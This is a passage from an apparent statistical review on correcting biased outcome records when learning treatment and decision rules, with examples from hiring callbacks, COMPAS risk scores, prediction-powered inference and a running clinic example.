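Zhang and colleagues applied their method to the callback experiment in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), for which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. Zhang and colleagues' auxiliary variable was résumé quality, which the experimenters had classed as high or low.

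An estimated 1.61% of the employers' decisions differed from the deserved ones (95% interval 0.85% to 2.36%). Almost all of these involved discrimination against Black-sounding names, with little favouritism towards White-sounding ones. The discrimination was concentrated among 100 to 200 résumés, nearly all for sales representative jobs, which had an estimated chance of about 60% of losing a deserved callback.

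The total of 1.61% does not depend on the auxiliary variable. Names were assigned at random and half the résumés had each kind, so if the bias runs one way, the share of wrong decisions is half the gap in callbacks, or 1.60%. The auxiliary variable is needed to divide this total between discrimination and favouritism and to identify which applicants deserved a callback, but those findings are less secure.

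Résumé quality is a doubtful auxiliary variable. Zhang and colleagues argue that it cannot influence the bias because employers never saw the "high" or "low" label. But the experimenters judged quality from features that employers could see, such as experience, skills and employment gaps. Zhang and colleagues hold many of these features constant, but their list omits the presence of an e-mail address, which appeared on 92% of high-quality résumés and 3% of low-quality ones.

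The callbacks also suggest that employers respond to quality differently depending on the name.

| Names | Callbacks, low quality | Callbacks, high quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding | 8.50% | 10.79% | 1.27 |
| Black-sounding | 6.19% | 6.70% | 1.08 |

Under the three conditions, the ratio for Black-sounding names should equal the ratio of deserved callbacks. The ratio for White-sounding names should be no larger, because favouritism adds undeserved callbacks at both quality levels. In the data it is larger, so solving the four equations with these averages gives a negative rate of favouritism, which is impossible.

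This could be chance, since the increase for Black-sounding names was not statistically significant, or it could disappear among résumés with similar features. But Zhang and colleagues' estimator does not allow negative rates, so a conflict of this kind would push the estimated favouritism towards zero. This may partly explain why they found little favouritism.

The one-way condition also holds only approximately. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that 8.4% of job advertisements led to more callbacks for White-sounding names and 3.5% led to more for Black-sounding names. Some of the 3.5% must be chance, because the résumés sent to each employer differed in more than the name. Zhang and colleagues show that small violations of the condition cause roughly proportional errors, but these can matter when callbacks are rare. If 10% of applicants deserve a callback, 40% of deserving Black applicants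 are refused, and 2% of undeserving ones get a callback, their approximation gives an estimated deserved rate of 13% instead of 10%.

By contrast, the condition that similar people deserve the same decision is best supported in this experiment, because the experimenters assigned the names at random. In real hiring records, applicants who look alike on paper may differ in ways the employer saw but the analyst cannot see.

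The choice of method affects which résumés are selected. Zhang and colleagues compared their rule with a standard model trained to predict the actual callbacks. Both selected about as many résumés as employers had. Of the résumés with Black-sounding names that their rule selected, the standard model rejected 65%. A model that could not use race still rejected 34% of them. These figures measure disagreement and cannot show which rule is right, because nobody recorded which résumés deserved callbacks.

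In a simulation where the conditions held and the deserved decisions were known, their rule ranked a random deserving applicant above a random undeserving one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the standard model. Measured against the recorded decisions instead, their rule scored 61% and the standard model 77%. Comparing the models on the records would therefore favor the wrong one, as in the admissions test. When undeserved decisions ran against the assumed direction 10% of the time, the method's 95% intervals for the overall share of unfair decisions contained the true value only about 84% of the time.

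### How much bias would change the decision

A clinic that does not trust such conditions can still use sensitivity analysis to find how large the bias would have to be to change its decision. If the assessor multiplies B's scores by a factor s, B's true effect is 7.2/s. This equals the cost of 8 when s is 0.9 and A's effect of 10 when s is 0.72. If the assessor instead subtracts points from treated patients only, B's true effect is 7.2 plus the points subtracted.

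| Possible error in B's scores | Treating B becomes worthwhile | B gets priority over A |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of points off every score | Never | Never |
| Every score multiplied by a factor | Factor below 0.9 | Factor below 0.72 |
| Points off treated patients' scores only | More than 0.8 points | More than 2.8 points |

The decision to refuse B is fragile, because it would be undermined if the assessor scored B 10% too low. Errors of that size are common in some kinds of record. In the JTPA trial, employers' reports captured only about 77% of the earnings that men in the control group reported in the survey. The decision to treat A is safer, because A's effect would fall to 8 only if the assessor had inflated A's scores by 25%.

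Errors that would not change the decision separately can change it together. With a recorded effect of 7.2, the true effect is 7.6 if the assessor multiplies B's scores by 0.95, and 7.7 if the assessor takes half a point off treated patients' scores. Neither effect covers the cost, but both errors together imply a true effect of (7.2 + 0.5)/0.95, or 8.1, which exceeds it. Chance error reduces the margin further. If the recorded effect has a standard error of 0.25, its 95% interval extends to about 7.7, and correcting for a scoring factor of 0.96 raises that upper limit to the cost.

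For yes/no outcomes, VanderWeele and Li give a calculation that takes one division. Suppose the programme appears to multiply a group's success rate by 1.5, and the clinic considers it worthwhile if the true multiplier is at least 1.2. The true multiplier can be below 1.2 only if treatment makes a recorded success more than 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, times as likely among people with the same true outcome. The clinic can then judge whether its assessors are likely to favour treated patients that much.

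### Sensitivity analysis for fairness checks

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) developed this approach in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* for risk scores in criminal justice, where the records show rearrests rather than reoffending, the outcome of interest. They ask how the result of a fairness check would change if some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. For simplicity, they assume that there are no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants are accurate. They make no assumption about which white defendants reoffended without being caught.

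Suppose a tool labels 40 of 100 white defendants high-risk, and the police rearrest 24 of the 40, or 60%. Suppose also that 10 of the 100 reoffended without being caught. If none of those 10 was labelled high-risk, the true reoffending rate in the high-risk group is still 60%. If all of them were, the rate is 34 out of 40, or 85%. Without further assumptions, any rate in between is possible.

Fogliato and colleagues applied such bounds to COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that journalists had accused of racial bias. Its defenders replied that it was calibrated, since Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. If just 4% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, the tool could fail the same test when measured by reoffending instead of rearrest, depending on which defendants they were. At 7%, it might fail regardless of which defendants they were.

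A tool that appears biased in the recorded data could also turn out not to be once hidden offences are counted. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it failed the calibration test for rearrest. It could pass the same test for reoffending if the police had missed as few as 6.9% of white reoffenders.

These results show that a calibration check on arrests is weak evidence about offending, in either direction. They do not show that either tool is biased or fair, because the smallest sufficient error usually requires an unlikely pattern, such as every missed reoffender having the same risk score. Assuming police miss the same share of reoffenders at every risk level would narrow the bounds, but that assumption would need justification.

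*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automated the method. The analyst draws a diagram of what influences the recorded outcome and sets a limit on the error, and a program finds the smallest and largest possible values of the fairness measure. The program reproduced the bounds that Fogliato and colleagues had derived by hand.

They then tested 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research. Small errors often made the checks uninformative, especially checks that depend heavily on the recorded outcome. Equality of selection rates, which does not use the outcome, was the most robust. In one dataset, when they allowed 5% of the outcomes to be wrong and another 5% of the population to be missing, the possible unfairness of a model trained to have equal error rates rose to the measure's maximum.

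Fawkes and colleagues also warn that convenient assumptions can make a result look more certain than it is. When they assumed that recording errors were unrelated to people's other characteristics, the range for one error rate in the COMPAS data shrank to a single value, even though the data were the same and the assumption may well be false. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time to see which ones produce the conclusion.

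### When a range is enough

Combining data with credible assumptions often gives a range of possible effects instead of a single value, an approach that *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes as partial identification. A range can be enough to choose a treatment, because the decision depends only on the sign of the effect minus the cost. If the true effect lies between L and U, then

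treat if L − c > 0

refuse if U − c < 0

and the decision is uncertain if the range from L − c to U − c includes zero, as Liu and Ghassami note for treatments without a cost.

Suppose the clinic has good reason to think the assessor multiplies B's scores by a factor between 0.75 and 0.85. B's true effect is then between 8.5 and 9.6 points. Throughout this range, treating B is worthwhile and A has priority if places are scarce. The clinic can therefore make both decisions correctly without knowing the exact bias or B's exact effect.

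In other settings too, the sign of an effect can be easier to establish than its size. *On a necessary and sufficient identification condition of optimal treatment regimes* (2020) shows that in studies where unknown factors influence who gets treated, patients' choices can reveal the sign of the treatment effect if the patients correctly anticipate their own benefit.

If the clinic knows only that the factor is between 0.7 and 1, B's true effect is between 7.2 and 10.3, and either treating or refusing B could be right. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) warns that even valid bounds may be too wide to guide treatment. It bases its rules on a minimax criterion, which guards against the worst case. One version of this criterion compares the largest possible loss from each decision. Treating B could lose at most 0.8 points per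 patient, while refusing B could lose as much as 2.3, so the clinic would treat B.

That choice depends on the lower limit of 0.7. If the factor could not be below 0.85, refusing B would lose at most 0.5 points per patient, and the same criterion would favour refusal. The clinic therefore has to justify its limits with evidence from outside the records, such as a second measurement of some of B's patients. If the error is a constant factor and there are enough places, the clinic only needs to find out whether that factor is above or below 0.9.

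## Learning a rule from corrected outcomes

A clinic that has re-measured some patients to look for bias can also use those measurements to correct its rule. An organisation without a second measurement can sometimes correct its records, but it needs stronger assumptions.

### Subtracting the measured error

Suppose the clinic takes a reference measurement R of a random sample of B's treated patients and a random sample of its untreated ones. As before, ē_B1 and ē_B0 are the average errors, Y − R, in the two samples, and τ_B is the recorded effect among all of B's patients. Then

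corrected effect = τ_B − (ē_B1 − ē_B0)

When the assessor multiplies B's scores by 0.6, the average errors are −24.8 in the treated arm and −20 in the untreated arm, so the corrected effect is 7.2 + 4.8 = 12. When the assessor takes 14 points off treated patients' scores only, the corrected effect is −2 + 14 = 12. The clinic can make this correction without knowing which kind of bias it has, as long as it has a random sample in each arm and a reference whose own error is the same in both.

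Statisticians have recently developed this idea under the name "prediction-powered inference", which Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, explain. It was designed for studies that measure an expensive outcome for a few people and use a machine-learning model to predict it for many more. In one of their examples, the model predicts house prices from satellite images. A biased score can take the place of the prediction. In each arm,

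corrected average = average of Y among patients without a reference + average of (R − Y) among patients with one

A common variant averages Y over all patients in the first term. The clinic can apply this variant patient by patient. If it re-measured a fraction q of the patients in an arm, it replaces each of their scores with

Y + (R − Y)/q

and leaves the other scores alone. Suppose ten patients all scored 36 and would all have a reference of 60, but the clinic re-measured only one of them. That patient's corrected outcome is 36 + 24/0.1 = 276, and the other nine keep their 36. The value of 276 is absurd for one person, but the ten values average 60, which is right. The clinic can then use these corrected outcomes in the learning methods described at the start, including those that score whole policies without first estimating effects.

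### What the correction costs

The corrected average has two sources of chance error. If n_u patients in an arm have only a score and n_r also have a reference,

variance = Var(Y)/n_u + Var(R − Y)/n_r

Suppose B has 1,000 patients in each arm and the clinic re-measures 100 of them. The standard deviation is 20 points for true recovery, 13.4 for the scores and 10 for the errors. A factor of 0.6 and a little random noise would produce the last two values. The table shows the estimates the clinic would get on average.

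| Data used | Estimated effect for B | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores, uncorrected | 7.2 | 0.6 | 6.0 to 8.4 |
| Re-measured patients only | 12 | 2.8 | 6.5 to 17.5 |
| All scores, corrected | 12 | 1.5 | 9.0 to 15.0 |

The corrected estimate is less precise than the uncorrected one, but the uncorrected one is biased. Using the reference measurements alone also removes the bias, but the resulting estimate is too imprecise for the clinic to decide whether treating B is worth the cost of 8. The combined estimate is precise enough to decide this. The clinic would have to re-measure about 333 patients per arm to get the same precision from reference measurements alone. The combined estimate still doesn't settle whether B should have priority over A, whose effect is 10.

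When the reference sample is a small share of the total, a formula in Song and colleagues implies that adding the scores improves precision only if their covariance with the true outcome is more than half their variance. If B's scores were unrelated to recovery, including them would raise the standard error from 2.8 to 3.5. Refined versions of the method avoid this loss, for example by giving uninformative scores less weight.

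Song and colleagues also use the housing data to show two ways to misuse the method. The first is to train the prediction model on the same houses later used to correct it. The model's errors then look too small, and the confidence intervals come out too narrow. A clinic would make this mistake if it used the same re-measured patients to build a model of true recovery and to check it. The second is to apply the method when the chance of having a reference depends on the outcome itself. In that case, every method they tried was biased, including the one that used only the true prices.

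A detailed rule needs more references than a simple one. If the clinic divides its 100 re-measured patients per arm among ten kinds of patient, each kind has only ten per arm, and the estimated change in error for each kind has a standard error of 4.5 points, almost as large as the bias of 4.8. The clinic could instead assume that the change in error is the same for everyone in B and estimate it once. This estimate is much more precise, but it leaves some bias in the rule if the assessor is harsher with some B patients than with others.

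### Correcting the loss function

Guerdan and colleagues correct yes/no outcomes during the training of the prediction model. They want the true probability of the outcome under decision t (1 for treat, 0 for do not treat) among people with characteristics x, written p_t*(x). The earlier formula for yes/no outcomes gives the recorded probability:

p_t(x) = a_t + (1 − a_t − b_t) p_t*(x)

where a_t and b_t are the false positive and false negative rates under that decision. The rates may differ between treated and untreated people, but not between people who got the same decision. Their sum must be less than 1. The method also needs unconfoundedness and overlap, because it learns from past decisions.

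A model learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction f is. Write ℓ(f, 1) for the loss if the outcome turns out to be yes and ℓ(f, 0) for the loss if it is no. Training on faulty records minimises the wrong total, so Guerdan and colleagues replace ℓ with a surrogate loss, building on earlier work on mislabelled data:

surrogate loss if the record says yes = [(1 − a_t) ℓ(f, 1) − b_t ℓ(f, 0)] / (1 − a_t − b_t)

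surrogate loss if the record says no = [(1 − b_t) ℓ(f, 0) − a_t ℓ(f, 1)] / (1 − a_t − b_t)

Suppose there are no false positives and the records miss 40% of true cases. A recorded no keeps its ordinary loss, ℓ(f, 0), and a recorded yes gets a loss of (ℓ(f, 1) − 0.4 ℓ(f, 0))/0.6. Of 100 people who truly have the outcome, 60 are recorded as yes and together contribute 100 ℓ(f, 1) − 40 ℓ(f, 0). The 40 missed cases contribute 40 ℓ(f, 0), so the total is 100 ℓ(f, 1), the same as with accurate records.

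Dividing by 1 − a_t − b_t also magnifies random error. With the error rates found among care-programme enrollees, 0.64 and 0.13, the divisor is only 0.23, so the method would need far more data.

The surrogate loss does not correct for past selection. To predict everyone's outcome under decision t, the model learns only from people who got that decision, and they may not resemble the whole population. Guerdan and colleagues therefore weight each person by

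w(x) = P(T = t) / P(T = t | X = x)

where T is the decision the person got. If the clinic treated half its patients overall but only 20% of those over 70, each treated patient over 70 gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5.

The full procedure splits the data into three parts. The analyst estimates the error rates on the first part and the chance of treatment on the second, then trains the model on the third with the weighted surrogate loss. The analyst does this for both decisions and subtracts one prediction from the other to get a corrected effect for each kind of person, which any of the effect-based rules can use.

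### Anchor points

The surrogate loss requires error rates, which the records alone do not reveal. The equation for p_t(x) has two unknowns, a_t and b_t, so the analyst can solve for them given two points where the true probability is known. Guerdan and colleagues call these assumptions anchors and propose three kinds:

- A minimum anchor assumes that some people have no chance of the outcome. Any recorded cases among people like them must be false positives, so the lowest recorded probability equals a_t.
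- A maximum anchor assumes that some people are certain to have the outcome. The highest recorded probability then equals 1 − b_t.
- A base-rate anchor uses the true average from elsewhere, such as a study of how many heart attacks go undiagnosed.

Any two of these anchors identify both error rates. If the recorded probabilities run from 0.05 to 0.75, the minimum and maximum anchors give a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 25%. Each anchor has to hold separately for treated and untreated people.

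### Tests of the correction

In the earlier simulation with 60,000 people, Guerdan and colleagues predicted the outcome each person would have without treatment and varied the error rates among the untreated. All the models in this table separated treated from untreated people. The figures are percentages of correct predictions, averaged over ten runs.

| False positives, false negatives | No error correction | Estimated rates | Known rates | Trained on true outcomes |
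|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 40% | 51.4 | 69.1 | 73.7 | 77.1 |
| 10%, 30% | 68.2 | 66.0 | 73.4 | 77.1 |
| 20%, 20% | 75.1 | 66.6 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
| 30%, 10% | 67.8 | 68.4 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| 40%, 0% | 61.9 | 64.6 | 75.0 | 76.9 |

When the two error rates differed, correcting with known rates recovered most of the lost accuracy. Correcting with estimated rates did worse than no correction in two of the five settings. The gap at error rates of 10% and 30% is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap at 20% and 20% is not. Equal error rates leave a 50% cut-off in the right place, so the correction had little bias to remove in that setting and mostly added noise. Even correcting with known rates did slightly worse there than no correction.

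That result is specific to this test, which measured only whether each prediction was on the correct side of 50%. Equal error rates still shrink the measured treatment effect, so a clinic with a cost rule could need the correction even where this test shows no benefit.

The minimum and maximum anchor assumptions held exactly in this simulation, so the problems with estimated error rates came from estimation error. The method reads the rates off the lowest and highest points of a fitted curve, where the fit is often least reliable. With 40% false negatives, re-weighting raised accuracy from 67.1% to 73.7% when the error rates were known, but lowered it from 72.4% to 69.1% when they were estimated.

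Guerdan and colleagues ran two further tests on data from real people, with simulated errors in the outcomes. The first used data on 12,994 people living alone from Oregon's 2008 lottery for the chance to enrol in public health insurance, and the outcome was a new diagnosis of a chronic condition within a year. The second used data from the National Supported Work programme, a job-training experiment with 297 treated and 425 control participants, and the outcome was unemployment. To simulate errors, they flipped untreated people's outcomes at chosen rates. To imitate selection, they removed better-off lottery winners from the Oregon training data and added 2,490 people from the general population to the job-training controls.

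In the original data, treatment increased diagnoses by 1.5 percentage points and reduced unemployment by 7.7 points. Models that ignored the flipped outcomes gave badly biased estimates of these effects. When the error rates were known, the corrected models, with or without re-weighting, did about as well as a model trained on the original outcomes.

With estimated rates, the minimum and base-rate anchors worked well together, but any pair that included the maximum anchor did poorly. In the Oregon data, the highest predicted risk was about 0.85 for people who lost the lottery and 0.81 for those who won, so nobody was certain to get a diagnosis.

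A wrong maximum anchor can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose the records are perfect and 20% of people get a diagnosis whether or not they win. An analyst who assumes that the highest risk is really 1 will conclude that the records miss 15% of cases among losers and 19% among winners. Dividing by 0.85 and 0.81 turns the two rates into 23.5% and 24.7%. The correction alone produces this difference of 1.2 points, which is nearly as large as the real effect in Oregon.

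An organisation cannot use its own records to check an anchor, because they don't contain the true outcomes. Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing anchors with people who know the field. They also acknowledge that error rates often vary with personal characteristics, as in the care-management data, and suggest combining their method with existing methods that allow error rates to differ between groups.

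### Error rates from re-measured people

Statisticians have estimated error rates from re-measured people, instead of from anchors, since at least the early 1990s. *Q-learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Misclassified Binary Outcome* (Liu and He, 2024) uses this approach to learn two-stage treatment rules, in which the second decision can depend on what happened after the first. Some patients have both a true and a recorded outcome, and the rest have only the recorded one. The method finds the treatment effects and error rates that make the data from both groups most likely.

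The simulation included 2,000 patients, 30% of whom had a true outcome. The table shows how often each method chose the best treatment at both stages.

| False positives and false negatives | Records, uncorrected | True outcomes only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% each | 96.7% | 88.6% | 97.9% |
| 20% each | 88.8% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| 30% each | 77.6% | 88.4% | 93.0% |

When errors were rare, discarding the faulty records did more harm than using them uncorrected. This is partly because the error rates were the same for every patient, so the recorded effects shrank but kept their sign. If treatment had changed the error rates, the uncorrected records could have given some effects the wrong sign.

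Liu and He's real example shows how unstable a correction can be in a small trial. In a hospital programme to help 168 surgical patients stop smoking, 11 of the 146 patients whose breath tests indicated they still smoked said they had quit, a false positive rate of 7.5%. Because that rate is only an estimate, Liu and He tried several values. At 2.5%, the programme's benefit appeared to fall slightly with years of smoking, as it did in the uncorrected data, but at 5% it appeared to rise. All these estimates were too imprecise to rule out no relationship, so the trial could not show whether long-term smokers should get priority.

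The re-measured people are often not a random sample. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) describes an earlier estimator that averages the effect among re-measured people with the corrected effect among everyone else, and notes that it requires random selection. *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* relaxes this requirement for a trial in American children's clinics that compared two ways of getting clinicians to offer parents a gun-safety programme (storage advice and a free cable lock). Clinicians recorded at every visit whether they had delivered the programme. Researchers also surveyed parents, but few replied, and those who had received the programme may have been more willing to reply.

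Suppose that 60% of parents in one arm received the programme, and that 40% of these parents answer the survey but only 20% of the others do. The survey would then show that 75% received it. Suppose also that clinicians record 90% of real deliveries and wrongly record a delivery at 20% of the other visits, so the records show 62%. Correcting the records by the average error among parents who replied would give 64.5%, which is too high because parents who received the programme are overrepresented in the replies. If the clinicians' error rates are the same whether or not a parent replies, as they can be, the formula for yes/no outcomes gives the correct figure, (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 60%.

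The analyst does this separately in each arm, and the error rates can also depend on characteristics of the patient or clinic. The method requires that, among parents with the same true outcome and characteristics, the clinician's record is unrelated to whether the parent replies. This is plausible because parents do not see the record, but it could fail if clinicians who keep careful records also build better relationships with parents.

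### The best rule in a fair world

All these corrections try to recover the true outcome, whereas Nabi and colleagues target the outcome that would occur without unfair influences, which is the other meaning of "unbiased". Like the desert-decision method, theirs starts from a moral judgement. Their main example is a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate.

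The first step is to draw a diagram of what causes what and decide which routes from group to decision or outcome are impermissible. It might be wrong for a family's race to affect the decision directly, but acceptable for it to have an effect through behaviour that really predicts abuse. Write M for the acceptable intermediate factors and s and s′ for two groups. The impermissible effect on the outcome is

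E[Y(s, M(s′))] − E[Y(s′)]

This compares people's average outcome if they belonged to group s′ in every respect with their average outcome if they belonged to group s but kept the intermediate factors they would have in s′.

The analyst estimates the impermissible effects from the data, then finds the probability distribution closest to the real one in which those effects are zero or close to zero. The analyst learns the best rule in this "fair world". New cases still come from the real world, where group membership has an unfair influence, so the rule cannot use a new person's actual group or intermediate factors. In the main version, it averages over the values these would have in the fair world. Nabi and colleagues prove that the impermissible effects then stay at zero whichever rule the analyst chooses, as long as the statistical models are correct.

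They tested the method on simulated data for 5,000 people and two successive decisions, using two learning methods.

| Learning method | Best unrestricted rule | Best fair-world rule |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, which models outcomes | 7.22 | 6.10 |
| Value search, which scores whole policies | 7.62 | 6.27 |

The average outcome under the existing decisions was 4.82. The fair-world rules therefore improved on those decisions, but by only slightly more than half as much as the unrestricted rules did.

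They also applied the method to 5,278 defendants with COMPAS scores, treating a high score as a decision to detain. The data contained no measure of how good each decision was, so they assigned −1 to detaining someone, +1 to releasing someone who does not reoffend, and −θ to releasing someone who reoffends. The best unrestricted rule then detains people whose risk of reoffending is above 2/(1 + θ), which is 67% if θ is 2 and 50% if θ is 3. When θ is between 2 and 3, both the fair and the unrestricted rule would detain fewer people than the score-based rule. For most values of θ, the fair rule narrowed the racial gap in detention without closing it. When θ is above 3, both rules would detain more people than the score-based rule, so the choice of θ mattered at least as much as the fairness constraint.

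A fair-world rule does not correct a biased measurement. If the clinic had assigned treatment by lottery and averaged over group membership, it would get a single estimated effect for everyone, between B's recorded 7.2 and A's 10, so it could not recover B's true effect of 12.

### Can a fair rule leave everyone worse off?

A fair-world rule can be worse for every group than a rule that uses the information it ignores, even when the records are accurate. Suppose half of each group has arm injuries and half has leg injuries. A free treatment raises recovery from arm injuries by 10 points in group A but lowers it by 12 in group B. For leg injuries, it lowers recovery by 12 points in A and raises it by 10 in B. A rule that uses group membership treats A's arm injuries and B's leg injuries, so both groups gain an average of 5 points. If the groups are equally large, the average effect across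 them is −1 point for each injury, so a rule based on that average treats nobody.

The constraint here lowers recovery without the usual justification of making the groups more equal, because the unrestricted rule already treats both groups at the same rate and benefits them equally. A decision-maker who cared about recovery, equality or both would have no reason to prefer the fair-world rule.

Nabi and colleagues accept that their constraints sacrifice some effectiveness. They leave the choice of constraints to whoever uses the method, generally with input from policymakers, legal experts, ethicists or the public. The clinic could therefore decide that group membership is a legitimate medical reason for choosing a treatment. But at the child-welfare hotline, many people would object to investigating a family because of its race, even if it made the predictions more accurate. For them, the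 average outcome does not include everything that matters, so a rule with a lower average is not necessarily worse.

This reply is convincing for investigations and detention, where the decision itself can wrong someone. It is much weaker for medical care, where patients mostly want to recover. In either case, an organisation should estimate how much a constraint would worsen each group's outcomes before adopting it, which requires unbiased outcome measurements.

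### Rules for a bias known only within a range

Often the reference sample and the anchors give only a range for a group's true effect, from L to U. If the cost c lies inside that range, the clinic has to choose how to deal with the uncertainty.

Liu and Ghassami recommend a cautious rule for health care, which is to treat only if the lower end of the range is a benefit. They developed it for mismeasured patient characteristics, but the same logic applies to mismeasured outcomes. If treatment has a cost c, the clinic would treat only if L is above c.

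The combined rule lets clear evidence of harm override an apparent benefit. It starts with bounds on the average effect among patients with the same accurately measured characteristics. These bounds are wide but need relatively few assumptions. If the lower bound shows a benefit, the analyst estimates the effect separately for each recorded severity category, under several assumptions about how accurate the categories are. If any of these analyses shows clear harm, the rule withholds treatment. An inconclusive analysis doesn't change the decision to treat. A clinic could use a list of plausible assessor errors in the same way.

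This kind of caution suits a dangerous drug better than a rehabilitation programme. In the earlier example, where B's true effect is between 7.2 and 10.3 and the cost is 8, the cautious rule refuses B, which is the same decision the biased scores led to. The less reliable a group's records are, the wider its range of possible effects and the fewer of its members a cautious rule will treat.

The minimax rule, which favoured treating B in that example, counts missed benefits as well as harms. The worst loss from treating is c − L and the worst loss from refusing is U − c. Treatment has the smaller worst loss when

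(L + U)/2 > c

so the clinic only has to compare the middle of the range with the cost. For B the middle is about 8.7, just above the cost.

The clinic can reduce the worst loss further by treating only some of B's patients, chosen by lottery. If it treats a share d, the loss is d(c − L) when the effect is at the bottom of the range and (1 − d)(U − c) when it is at the top. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

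d = (U − c)/(U − L)

For B, d is 74%, and the worst loss falls from 0.8 points per patient to about 0.6. The lottery also creates comparable groups of treated and untreated patients, whom the clinic can re-measure to narrow the range.

If places are scarce, the same range leads to a different decision. Giving a place to B instead of A could lose up to 2.8 points (10 − 7.2), while giving it to A could lose at most 0.3. A minimax rule therefore puts A first, although B's true effect in the running example is larger. This rule limits the clinic's worst possible loss within the range, but it cannot recover information missing from the records.

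The clinic can also defer a recommendation when the evidence is too uncertain, an option that *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) considers. Deferring helps only if whoever decides next has better information. In the care-management study, doctors reviewed the algorithm's selections but did little to correct its bias. For B's patients, the clinic would do better to use the delay to take reference measurements than to pass the same scores to someone else.
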